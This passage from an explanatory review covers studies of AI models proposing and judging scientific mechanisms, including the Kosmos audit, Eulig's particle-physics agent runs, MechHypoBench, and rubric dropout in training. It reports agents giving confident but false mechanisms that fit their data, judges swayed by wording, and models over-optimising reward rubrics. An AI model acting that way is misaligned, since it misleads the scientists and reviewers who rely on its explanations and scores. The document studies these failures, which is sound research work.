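A null hypothesis is a claim that one thing has no effect on another, or that two things are unrelated. The study's summary states that no model spontaneously proposed one. The detailed results report only that human authors proposed null hypotheses infrequently and that every model, including those that could search the web, did so even less often.

This matters for mechanisms because ruling out a cause usually means showing that something makes no difference, as Stroek and Albrecht did when they added extra product to their iron catalyst. The prediction that extra product will not slow the reaction is dull, but a chemist who never considers it has one less reason to run the test.

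Bao and colleagues attribute the shortage to the scientific literature, since scientists seldom publish negative results. That seems plausible, but the task may also have contributed, because asking a model for a hypothesis to explain a puzzle implicitly encourages it to propose a positive cause. The researchers did not compare models before and after preference training, so they cannot say whether reviewers' preferences made the shortage worse.

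They also examined the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of papers with no null claims had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI may have changed how scientists write or choose their questions, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

### A reward model with a scientist's taste

Bao and colleagues converted each scientist's ratings into pairs and trained the reward model to predict which of two hypotheses about the same paper the scientist had rated higher. They used the standard preference formula, with an extra term that pushes the scores further apart when the ratings differ by more. The model has 14 billion parameters and scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately.

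On unseen biology hypotheses, the version trained for biology matched the scientist's choice of the more probable hypothesis 67% of the time, the more novel one 69% of the time, and the more feasible one 62% of the time. Leading general-purpose reward models matched the scientist's choices between 47% and 55% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The model's lead is smaller over AI judges that compare two hypotheses directly, which scored between 53% and 61%, although their verdicts changed when the researchers reworded the question. Bao and colleagues also note that their model exceeds the 61% rate at which two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better. That rate comes from finished papers in other fields, so it is weak evidence of how often a second biologist would have agreed with the first about these hypotheses.

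If a developer used this model as a training reward for explanations of slow reactions, the probability score would reward explanations that give the cause a specialist expects. That is usually sensible, and it would probably filter out many explanations based on bad chemistry. But it would also reward mistakes that specialists share, just as a panel of physicians in 1840 would have given a high rating to an explanation that blamed disease on bad air.

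The novelty score would have the opposite effect, since scientists rated hypotheses as less novel the more these resembled their own. If the reward model reproduced the scientists' rating habits exactly and the developer added its three scores with equal weight, an increase of 0.1 in similarity would raise the total by about 0.26 points (0.34 + 0.23 − 0.32, before rounding). If novelty counted double, the same increase would slightly lower the total. The weights would determine whether training favoured familiar or surprising mechanisms, but no weighting would make the total include experimental results.

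Null hypotheses would be a particular problem. The models in the survey rarely proposed them, so the reward model had few examples of how scientists rate them. Gao and colleagues attributed over-optimisation mainly to answers unlike those used to fit the reward model, and a well-reasoned "no effect" would be such an answer. Its score might be too low or too high, and either way would not reflect anyone's considered opinion.

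### AI judges of hypotheses and proposals

Bao and colleagues used the survey to check AI judges against a large number of experts. They asked three models to rate the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any quality, so the best judge accounted for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference. A model trained on such ratings would learn very little from them, because the reward would be nearly the same for every hypothesis.

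A judge whose ratings correlate weakly with scientists' ratings could still be good at recognising true hypotheses, since the judge could in principle be right where they disagree.

Experts also disagree with each other, as Baig, Joren and Benton found when they built *TASTE* (August 2026). It tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs.

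Before discussion, another researcher agreed with a given preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence but stayed close to chance for those held with less. Researchers had about six minutes to consider each proposal alone and another four to discuss it. They might have agreed more with more time, but people who rate answers for training rarely get longer.

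Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs of proposals, on which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at a low one. No other model did clearly better than guessing.

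On the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that *TASTE* had allowed the researchers, but not the models, to talk to each other. One of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

Two of the models' faults would matter in training. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were responding to, although the models were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. If the question were "Why did the reaction slow down?", a judge with this bias might well prefer a paragraph that names a cause to one that recommends testing the liquid for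 metal.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort research proposals into sound and unsound ones. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the standard of correctness is again expert judgement, here from experts who had read only the proposals. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When instructed to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. Because leniency depends so much on the wording of the instructions, a judge's leniency on one test is a poor guide to how lenient it will be when its ratings are used as rewards.

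Some tests use later events as the standard. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that the same community published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers, and had more trouble choosing a concrete approach than choosing a direction. *TastyBench* asked models which of two projects would gather citations faster, and found Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 about equally ineffective. Later papers and citations are more independent than a panel's opinion, but a false mechanism can lead to many of both before anyone refutes it.

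### Checking an AI scientist's statements one by one

For mechanism explanations, the most relevant figure comes from an audit of Kosmos, a system made by Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal, and it spends up to 12 hours writing analysis code and searching the literature. It then produces reports in which every statement cites either its code or a paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, extracted 102 statements from three reports and had expert scientists check them without seeing the cited code or papers. The experts marked a statement as supported if their own analysis reproduced it or they found support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

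| Type of statement | Share accurate | Number that fits this share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Mitchener and colleagues report the percentages and the total, and the counts in the last column are worked out from those. Interpretations made up less than a fifth of the statements but more than a third of the errors. Mechanism explanations are mostly interpretations, because they use existing knowledge to explain why the data look as they do. In the catalyst example, "the rate halved between the first hour and the third" would be an analysis, and "by-products often stick to this metal" would be a claim from the literature. "By-products blocked the active sites" would be the interpretation, which can be wrong even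 when the other two are right.

With only nineteen interpretations, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 34% to 80%. All nineteen came from three reports that the makers of Kosmos had chosen as representative. The gap in accuracy between interpretations and the other statements is still larger than chance would usually produce. The experts' verdicts also don't settle whether an interpretation is true, since it can agree with the literature and still be false in the case at hand.

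Seven academic groups that used Kosmos estimated that the findings of one full run would have taken them about six months on average to produce. They rated the valuable findings as moderately to completely novel, with moderate to high depth of reasoning. The published audit does not show whether the interpretations that impressed these scientists most were also accurate, because the experts who checked the 102 statements judged their accuracy but did not score how convincing each one was.

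### Proposed mechanisms and what became of them

Kosmos proposed one mechanism that matched the conclusion of a then-unpublished study by Kamal and colleagues. The researchers had activated a group of temperature-regulating neurons in mice. The animals cooled to about 22°C and afterwards suffered less brain injury, while mice that the researchers kept warm got no protection. The team then measured small molecules in the animals' brains. Kosmos was given these measurements and asked which metabolic changes might explain the protection. It found that the raw materials for nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) had mostly decreased while several finished nucleotides had increased. It concluded that the cooled brain was recycling old nucleotides, a process called salvage that uses less energy than making new ones from scratch. Nine of the 15 molecules that Kosmos ranked highest were also among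 the team's.

This shows that Kosmos can reason from data to a mechanism about as well as a specialist team. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is right, because Kosmos and the scientists were looking at the same measurements. Kosmos tried to rule out the rival explanation, that the brain was making new nucleotides, by showing that nucleotide levels did not follow the levels of their starting materials. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule it out, because the data give the amount of each molecule at one moment, not how fast cells make it or use it up. A higher level could mean that cells are making more of a molecule or using less of it. The measurements also do not show that salvage protected the brain. Kamal and colleagues wrote only that it "could support" energy conservation and repair.

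Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three other Kosmos hypotheses, all about radiation biology. They tested whether randomly chosen genes did as well as the genes Kosmos had named, using the public data Kosmos had analysed rather than new experiments.

The data did not support the first hypothesis, in which Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair machinery before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that helps make damaged cells stop dividing or die. The hypothesis predicted a positive correlation, but the correlation across four types of cell was −0.40, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos derived the hypothesis from textbook biology, since damaged DNA does activate p53. If so, a true general mechanism made a doubtful specific claim sound established, much as accurate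 details made false diagnoses more convincing to the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study.

They call the hypothesis refuted, which is too strong. The data did not support it, but a test with only four types of cell could hardly have supported it. Four types can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those (8%) give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so even a perfect correlation would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance.

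The second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, as regulators of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The correlation was 0.23 for OGT, and about a third of random genes did at least as well. It was 0.70 for CDO1 across 16 cell types, and only 0.39% of random genes matched that. Nusrat and Nusrat count this result as the audit's clear success.

The CDO1 result may be weaker evidence than it looks. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 (0.39%) did at least as well, so anyone who searched all the genes in the data for strong correlations would expect to find dozens like CDO1. Kosmos had already been given these data when it proposed the gene, and the audit used the same data to confirm it. The audit's third hypothesis, that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment, had a mixed result. The set ranked patients better than about 98% of random sets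 did, but the difference in risk it found was not unusually large. The hypothesis was also a prediction that named no mechanism.

Kosmos proposed that CDO1 acts upstream of the other genes, which implies that changing its activity would change how the cells respond to radiation. A biologist could test this by switching CDO1 off in some of the cells, irradiating all of them, and comparing the two groups.

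## Tests in which the true mechanism is known

Until someone does that experiment, nobody can tell whether Kosmos's explanation is right. Researchers can avoid the wait by testing AI models on problems whose mechanism they already know, for instance because they programmed it into a simulation.

A model can fail such a test by leaving out all or important parts of the mechanism, or by confidently giving a false one. A false explanation is much more likely to mislead a reviewer, but both lower the model's score. Like most of the rating studies, these tests used finished models, so they cannot show whether training for approval makes false explanations more common.

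### Muons and electrons in ice

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave a particle physics problem to coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs. In the problem, a fast charged particle gives off a faint flash as it passes a light sensor in glacial ice, as in some neutrino detectors, and the sensor records when each photon arrives. The agents had to determine whether the arrival times can be used to tell an electron from a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The data came from Geant4, a standard simulation program, so Eulig could check each explanation against the simulated physics.

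Muons and electrons both travel faster than light does in ice, which makes them emit a cone of light called Cherenkov radiation. A muon flies straight, and only a short stretch of its track points the cone at the sensor. Light from that stretch arrives almost all at once, followed by a thin tail of late photons, some scattered by the ice and others emitted by electrons the muon knocked loose. An electron instead sets off a shower of secondary particles within a few metres, and the shower's light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

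A good way to tell them apart is therefore to measure how much of the light comes at the very start:

early fraction = photons within 1 nanosecond of the first / all photons from that particle

When the track passed 10 metres from the sensor, the early fraction averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, the sensor caught only about four photons per particle, and the averages were too close to tell apart without many more particles.

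The standard deviation of the arrival times is a worse measure, though a more obvious one. At 10 metres, a muon's sharp burst plus a few late arrivals has about the same standard deviation as an electron's broad burst. At 20 and 25 metres, the muon's is usually larger than the electron's, by 2 to 4 nanoseconds on average.

### Four prompts

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts. A result counted as correct if the agent's method, rerun on the agent's own data, reproduced the separation it had claimed.

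| What the prompt contained | What the agents mainly relied on | Correct result, false mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | Arrival times (3 runs), number of photons (2) | 3 of 5 |
| The question and five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | Number of photons (3), a wide early fraction (1), a statistical mixture (1) | 0 of 5 |
| The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | Early fraction (5) | 0 of 5 |
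| Two candidate measures, with a false claim about one of them | Various timing measures (4), number of photons (1) | 1 of 5 |

When the prompt supplied the formula, all five agents applied it well and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres. When the prompt gave only the question, none found a timing measure that worked across the whole range of distances. The agents could evidently do the analysis once they knew what to measure, but could not reliably work that out themselves.

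The compulsory steps brought the agents closer to the true mechanism. All five computed some version of the early fraction, but four counted photons over at least 5 nanoseconds, which mixed the muon's sharp burst with the rest of the light. These four saw little difference between the particles and dropped the measure. They failed to find the mechanism but did not give false explanations, because they offered no mechanism for the measure they finally chose. The steps may therefore have prevented false explanations partly by discouraging the agents from giving any explanation.

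### Why a measure can work at 10 metres and fail further out

Three of the agents that had only the question made the same mistake. They too calculated the share of early photons, but defined "early" as the first 20–25% of the time between a particle's first and last photon. At 10 metres this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which looks like an excellent result, but at 25 metres it was 0.51 for both.

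The difference at 10 metres came from the number of photons. The sensor typically caught 114 photons from an electron but only 14 from a muon. If most photons from either particle arrive within 10 nanoseconds, one of the 114 will probably still arrive much later, say at 100 nanoseconds. The first quarter of the period then lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains nearly all the light. With 14 photons, the last might arrive at 20 nanoseconds, so the first quarter lasts only 5 nanoseconds and contains a much smaller share of the light. At 25 metres the sensor caught about four photons from either particle, and the difference disappeared.

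The agents instead said that the electron's shower is compact, so its light arrives in a sharper burst. This explanation is neat and fits the numbers at 10 metres, but it is false. In the agents' data, the share of photons in the first nanosecond was about twice as high for muons, but none of the three agents calculated it. They did report that their measure weakened with distance, and a reader might take that caution as a sign that the explanation was also sound.

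Eulig's verdict on these three runs involves some interpretation. One agent wrote that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons". This is true of the measure that agent was using, but Eulig reads it as a claim about the sharp burst itself, which would make it false. Eulig also wrote the rule for classifying the runs and was the only person to apply it, although anyone can recompute the figures from the published data.

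The fourth Claude case is clearer. Its prompt falsely suggested that electrons should produce more early light. All five agents with this prompt checked the suggestion against their data and rejected it. One of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure, explaining that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early fraction as inconsistent, although muons had the higher value at all three distances in its table. A reviewer who saw the agent correct its prompt would have had some reason to trust it, and would have been misled by its explanation.

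Eulig also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt, and three of those eight runs combined a correct result with a false mechanism. Both models gave false mechanisms even with the prompt that included the compulsory steps. The total across all models was seven of 28 runs. An earlier abstract by Eulig gave the total as eight, apparently including a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres when its measure did little better than guessing. The final version treats that run as an ordinary wrong result.

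The figure of seven in 28 understates the problem for agents that have to work out the physics themselves. Seven runs had the physics in the prompt, and seven others gave no mechanism. Eulig classified the mechanisms given in eight of the remaining 14 runs as false or unsupported. However, Eulig chose a problem with a tempting wrong answer and presents the runs as evidence that the failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

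### Moving a claim to new conditions

Eulig proposes testing an agent's mechanism by using it to predict which way a measurement should change under a condition that the agent did not use as support, then obtaining data for that condition. If the prediction fails, a person should review the mechanism before anyone relies on it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, argued that electron showers spread the light out, so arrival times should vary more for electrons than for muons at every distance. In data the agent already had, the spread was larger for electrons at 10 metres (5.68 nanoseconds, compared with 4.73 for muons) but smaller at 20 metres (9.10 nanoseconds, compared with 10.25).

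This check caught four of the seven false mechanisms. The other three came from the agents that had misdefined "early" and limited their claims to short distances. Eulig caught them by calculating the share of photons in the first nanosecond, which only someone who already knows the right measure can do. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new cases. A false mechanism can also pass by making the right prediction.

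A correct prediction can also fail by chance. In another Gemini 2.5 Flash run, the agent said that muons have the wider spread, but at 25 metres they had the narrower one. When Eulig pooled all the runs at that distance, muons did have the wider spread. The order had reversed in 5 of the 26 runs, so a correct prediction about the spread at 25 metres would fail this check about one time in five. Repeating the run reduces this risk and takes little effort in a simulation.

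For the slowing reaction, the corresponding check is to clean the catalyst and see whether the rate recovers. It needs only the explanation and a new experiment, not a reviewer who knows the answer. But the chemist has to run the experiment in a laboratory, whereas simulating a particle takes almost no effort.

### Predicting comparisons that the agent has not seen

Eulig's runs all concern one problem. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, built MechHypoBench, a set of 300 problems based on mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields. They turned each mechanism into a program. To make the data realistic, they took experimental conditions from unrelated real datasets and used the program to calculate the outcomes, with some noise. In their chemistry example, how selectively a reaction makes the wanted product depends on the reactant's concentration,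 the state of the catalyst's surface, the catalyst's earlier treatment, and the stage of the reaction. Xie and colleagues also replaced the technical labels so that an agent could not simply remember the paper.

The agent analyses part of the data and writes a hypothesis in prose. A second AI model reads the hypothesis, without seeing any data, and works out what it implies for pairs of withheld conditions that differ in one respect. For instance, if only the concentration rises, the second model gives the probabilities that selectivity rises, falls or stays the same. How convincing the hypothesis sounds does not count directly.

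The first score, agreement, is the share of comparisons in which the direction with the highest probability is the true one. The second is a penalty:

penalty = average of −log(probability given to the true direction)

The penalty is 0.11 for giving the true direction a probability of 90% and 3.0 for giving it 5%. A hypothesis that confidently implies the wrong outcome therefore scores much worse than a vague one.

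| What the second model read | Agreement, easy and hard tasks | Penalty, easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mechanism, with equations | 96.8%, 97.5% | 0.17, 0.13 |
| Correct mechanism, in words | 87.6%, 82.9% | 0.46, 0.54 |
| Best agent's hypotheses | 64.9%, 50.8% | 0.93, 1.32 |
| A mismatched hypothesis | 38.1%, 39.9% | 2.92, 3.15 |
| Nothing | 16.7%, 16.8% | 1.94, 2.00 |

The best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to a library of guides to scientific analysis. The guides made little difference, since Codex scored 64.6% and 49.3% without them. AI-Scientist-v2, a research system that used the same model, did somewhat worse than Codex, which is a general-purpose agent.

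The last two rows of the table are controls that distinguish having no mechanism from having the wrong one. With no hypothesis to read, the second model was right about 17% of the time, worse than the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because it usually answered "no change". With a mismatched hypothesis, it was right more often, but its penalty rose by about half because the false text had made it confident and its wrong answers were badly wrong. A score that counts only right answers would therefore rank a false mechanism above no mechanism.

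Giving each of the three directions a probability of one third results in a log loss of 1.10. The best agent's hypotheses had a lower loss on the easy tasks, but a loss of 1.32 on the hard ones. By this measure, a reader would have done better on the hard tasks by ignoring the hypotheses and treating the directions as equally likely.

Missing answers may explain that result. The general-purpose agents had 30 minutes per task and produced valid hypotheses for between 214 and 289 of the 300 tasks, depending on the agent and model. Xie and colleagues scored each missing hypothesis as if the agent had read nothing, a penalty of about 2.0 on hard tasks. If the best agent had failed to answer about a quarter of the hard tasks, the hypotheses it did write would have scored no worse than equal guesses. An agent that runs out of time has not misled anyone, so separate scores for the hypotheses that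 agents did write would help.

The weaker agents have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 28.8% agreement on the hard tasks, less than the mismatched hypotheses did. Missing answers probably explain some of this. The choice of tasks may explain more, because a task counted as hard if a method that looks at one variable at a time got at least six of ten comparisons wrong. An agent that reported the patterns this method finds as the mechanism would get most comparisons wrong too.

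Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents summaries of how outcomes varied across the conditions in the data. Agreement rose by 10 percentage points for each agent on a sample of 40 tasks. The summaries contained no new observations, so the agents had been overlooking evidence they already had. Asking them to keep structured notes raised agreement by only about 2 points.

Part of the gap between the best agent and the correct description arises because the agent has to infer the mechanism from data, whereas the second model scored 87.6% and 82.9% after reading it in words. McCormick's proof that several mechanisms can fit the same data applies here too. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only comparisons that the observations supported well enough, but they did not establish that a perfect analyst could have reached the right mechanism.

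### Signalling networks in cells

Researchers have worked out some biological mechanisms in detail and tested them against many experiments. Cells respond to hormones and to stretching through signalling networks, in which one molecule switches another on or off. Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, asked GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to reconstruct three such networks from lists of their parts. Specialists had already built networks for the same processes by hand from the literature. The researchers then turned each AI-generated network into a simulation and compared its predictions with published experiments, such as how a heart muscle cell responds to a hormone.

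| Network | Links the AI models reproduced | Experiments predicted by AI networks | Experiments predicted by the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of heart muscle cells | 38–64% | 6–33% | 95% |
| Activation of fibroblasts (cells that form scar tissue) | 24–60% | 17–22% | 82% |
| Response to stretching | 29–65% | 6–15% | 77% |

The models did well on famous pathways and on the first step, where a hormone binds to its receptor. They did worse on later steps that differ between cell types, such as which genes a heart muscle cell switches on. A signal has to pass through every link in a chain, so a few missing links can ruin a prediction. If a network contains a random 60% of the true links, a given four-link pathway has only a 13% chance of being complete. A description of a pathway could similarly get most steps right and still be useless for predicting a drug's effect.

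Most of these errors are missing links rather than false ones. Before running the main simulations, Tewari and colleagues deleted every link that was not in the hand-built network, which removed any invented links from the AI networks. When they kept the extra links, predictions improved substantially for the fibroblast network and changed little for the other two. Some of the extra links may be real ones that the specialists missed, or the denser networks may have carried more signals by chance.

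Even the extra links are weak evidence of overconfidence. The prompt required at least one interaction for every item on the list, so a model could not answer "none known" for any of them. The script also replied "That looks great!" after each batch, whatever the model had written.

In the study's published peer reviews, one reviewer thought three networks were too few, and Tewari and colleagues added a fourth test, on the central metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. The models reproduced 64–91% of its reactions, but most of the resulting networks either could not run or predicted no growth on any food source. The reviewer also pointed out that the lists contained exactly the right genes, whereas a biologist would not know in advance which genes matter. The models therefore had an easier task than a biologist would, which makes their poor results more striking.

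The same reviewer objected that the first version counted only the true links that models found, not the false ones they added. Tewari and colleagues then reported both and warned against relying on overall accuracy. The heart muscle network has 191 of 11,236 possible links, so a model that proposed none would be 98% accurate.

The reviewer's last objection was that simulations with so many adjustable parameters can be made to fit anything. Tewari and colleagues replied that the hand-built networks had predicted the results of experiments that nobody had used to build them. This is a good answer for the hand-built networks, but it is less clear that the same settings are fair to an AI network with different gaps.

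Newer models do only slightly better. In the 2025 preprint of the study, older models reproduced 24–58% of the links and predicted 5–26% of the experiments. Newer models reproduced 24–65% of the links and predicted 6–33% of the experiments.

### Genes chosen at random

If a model must always name something, a test can't show whether it can detect that there is nothing to find. Biologists often have a list of genes that respond together and want to know what function they share. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) asked five models to name the shared function, explain it, and rate their confidence from 0 to 1. As a control, they included lists of genes picked at random. These genes generally share no function beyond chance, so any function a model confidently names is almost certainly false.

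GPT-4 gave 87% of the random lists a confidence of zero and did not name them, but it gave 98% of the real lists high or medium confidence. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct were about as good as GPT-4 at naming the real lists, but were also confident about the random ones. A developer who tested only real lists would have seen little difference between the three models.

A newer and larger test was less reassuring. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, took 4,146 gene lists with a known function and gradually replaced the genes with random ones. They asked GPT-4o for up to five functions each time. Its average confidence was 0.75 for the true lists and 0.69 for lists in which every gene was random. It could have given fewer functions as the lists became meaningless, but it gave at least 99% of the maximum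 number at every stage.

Tan and colleagues took a set of genes involved in organising the connections between nerve cells and replaced half of them with random genes. GPT-4o still proposed "Synaptic Plasticity and Learning", with a confidence of 0.75. That answer is partly right, since the other half did belong together. Even after the researchers had replaced all the genes, the model proposed five functions, with confidences between 0.50 and 0.70.

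The prompts may explain why the two studies disagree. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues told the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" when they had no confidence, whereas Tan and colleagues asked for several functions. Tan and colleagues also used a later model, and nobody appears to have tried both prompts on the same model. A reviewer who sees only a stated confidence of 0.7 cannot know whether the instructions allowed a lower number.

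Tan and colleagues also developed a statistical test that does respond to random genes. It checks whether the description of a proposed function matches descriptions of the listed genes better than descriptions of genes outside the list. The share of proposed functions that passed fell from 83.2% for true lists to 43.2% when half the genes were random and 6.4% when all were. A function that passes agrees with what papers report about those genes, but the genes may not be performing it in the cells a biologist is studying. The same limit applies to GeneAgent, which checks its own claims against biological databases. Wang, Jin and colleagues (*GeneAgent*, 2025) found that it was more accurate than GPT-4 on 1,106 gene lists.

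### Relations that scientists reported later

Checking a hypothesis against existing papers is less useful when the hypothesis is supposed to be new. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, therefore tested models on findings published after the models' training data ended. Their test, TruthHypo, contains 2,024 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene. For each pair, the model must predict whether the first increases the activity of the second, decreases it, or has no relation to it. About a third of the pairs had no known relation.

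GPT-4o did best of the four models, answering 61.8% of questions correctly from memory and 67.0% when it could also consult older papers and a database of known relations. Newer models may do better. The task is simpler than explaining a mechanism because it covers a single link and offers three possible answers.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models could often tell that two things were connected but not how, but they overstate how well their figures support this. On chemicals and genes, GPT-4o working from memory scored 80.7 out of 100 for finding connections, on a measure that combines the share of its claimed links that were real with the share of real links that it claimed. A model that claimed a link for every pair would have scored 80.0. With papers and the database, GPT-4o scored 89.7, a real improvement, but it still got the relation right for only 69.3% of those pairs.

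Getting the direction of an effect wrong is a serious error in a mechanism explanation. If a chemical lowers a gene's activity but the explanation has it raising that activity, every later step may read just as smoothly and predict the opposite outcome.

Xiong and colleagues also broke each model's reasoning into single claims and had an AI model check whether older papers or the database supported them. For GPT-4o-mini's hypotheses about chemicals and genes, 79% of the claims had support, but only 61% of the conclusions were right. Among hypotheses with more than 80% of their claims supported, 73% were right, so support for the individual steps is a useful but imperfect sign of truth. The audit of Kosmos found a similar gap in accuracy between its separate statements and its interpretations.

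### What experts judged

Experts took part in three of these studies, but no expert had to accept or reject an explanation that the researchers knew to be true or false. Eulig's reports would suit such an experiment. Particle physicists could read each report and say whether they accept its mechanism, first from the text alone and then with the arrival times as well.

The ten reviewers who worked with Xie and colleagues rated the problems, not the agents' hypotheses. After Xie and colleagues rebuilt 17 mechanisms that the reviewers had found incoherent, the reviewers gave the problems average scores of 4.5 to 5 out of 5 for coherence, consistency, clarity and valid answers.

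Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues had GPT-4 explain what the genes in each of 20 lists from laboratory experiments do together, which nobody had established. Four scientists checked the explanations and found support in the literature for every stated fact in 354 of 403 sentences (88%). Most of the other sentences were speculation about what a gene does, and 15 gave a gene the wrong role. This was a check of facts, and an explanation can be correct about each gene but wrong about what the genes do together.

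Only Xiong and colleagues asked experts which explanation they believed. They had GPT-4o-mini write several free-form hypotheses about the same background information, then selected 54 pairs in which one hypothesis had much better support in the literature than the other. When two experts judged which hypothesis in each pair was more likely to be true, they picked the better-supported one 59% of the time. Xiong and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but the significance they report matches a calculation that treats the verdicts as 108 independent choices. The choices were not independent, because both experts judged the same 54 pairs and agreed on 80% of them, so the preference could easily be due to chance. No one tested the hypotheses in a laboratory, so there is no way to tell how often the experts believed the wrong one.

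## Trials of safeguards in training and review

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes applying a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues showed, but it costs more and cannot add criteria missing from the rubric. Researchers have also tried changing the rubric, replacing the judge's opinion with the result of an experiment, and giving reviewers more to read than a single explanation.

### Dropping criteria at random

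A model trained on the same criterion at every step can eventually learn the easiest way to satisfy it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made this harder by ignoring a new random subset of each rubric's criteria at every step. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep them comparable. The judge still marked the whole rubric, so the method needed no extra judge calls.

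The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded the model's answers to questions from other test sets. The table shows the average score Claude gave late in training (steps 400 to 600) and the best score that the model without dropout reached at any point.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Best score without dropout |
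|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. In every row, stopping training without dropout at its best point would have given a higher score than the late score with dropout. A developer can find that point only by using a stricter judge, though occasional checks take far fewer resources than using that judge for every reward.

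The gains in medicine are also no larger than the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. In science, the largest model's gains of six or seven points are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

The method may work by making it less reliable to depend on a single trick. Suppose that training drops each criterion with probability f, and that c is the amount one criterion contributes to an answer's lead over the other answers in its group. Then, before rescaling,

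average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ c²

When f is 0.5, an answer's four-point lead has a standard deviation of 2 if it comes from one criterion, but only 1 if four criteria contribute one point each. The training signal is therefore noisier for an answer whose lead comes from one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

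Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat one requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together removes all three about half the time. Grouped dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from the second pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In that model's first pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

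The most encouraging result for mechanism explanations is that, at step 600, the largest science model met 64.8% of the criteria about limitations with 50% dropout and 52.4% without. A model that kept the habit of stating limitations might be more likely to mention that leaching could also explain the slow reaction. But if no criterion depends on what is in the liquid, a leaching explanation and a blocked-sites explanation will get the same score under every random selection of criteria.

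### Attacking a rubric before training

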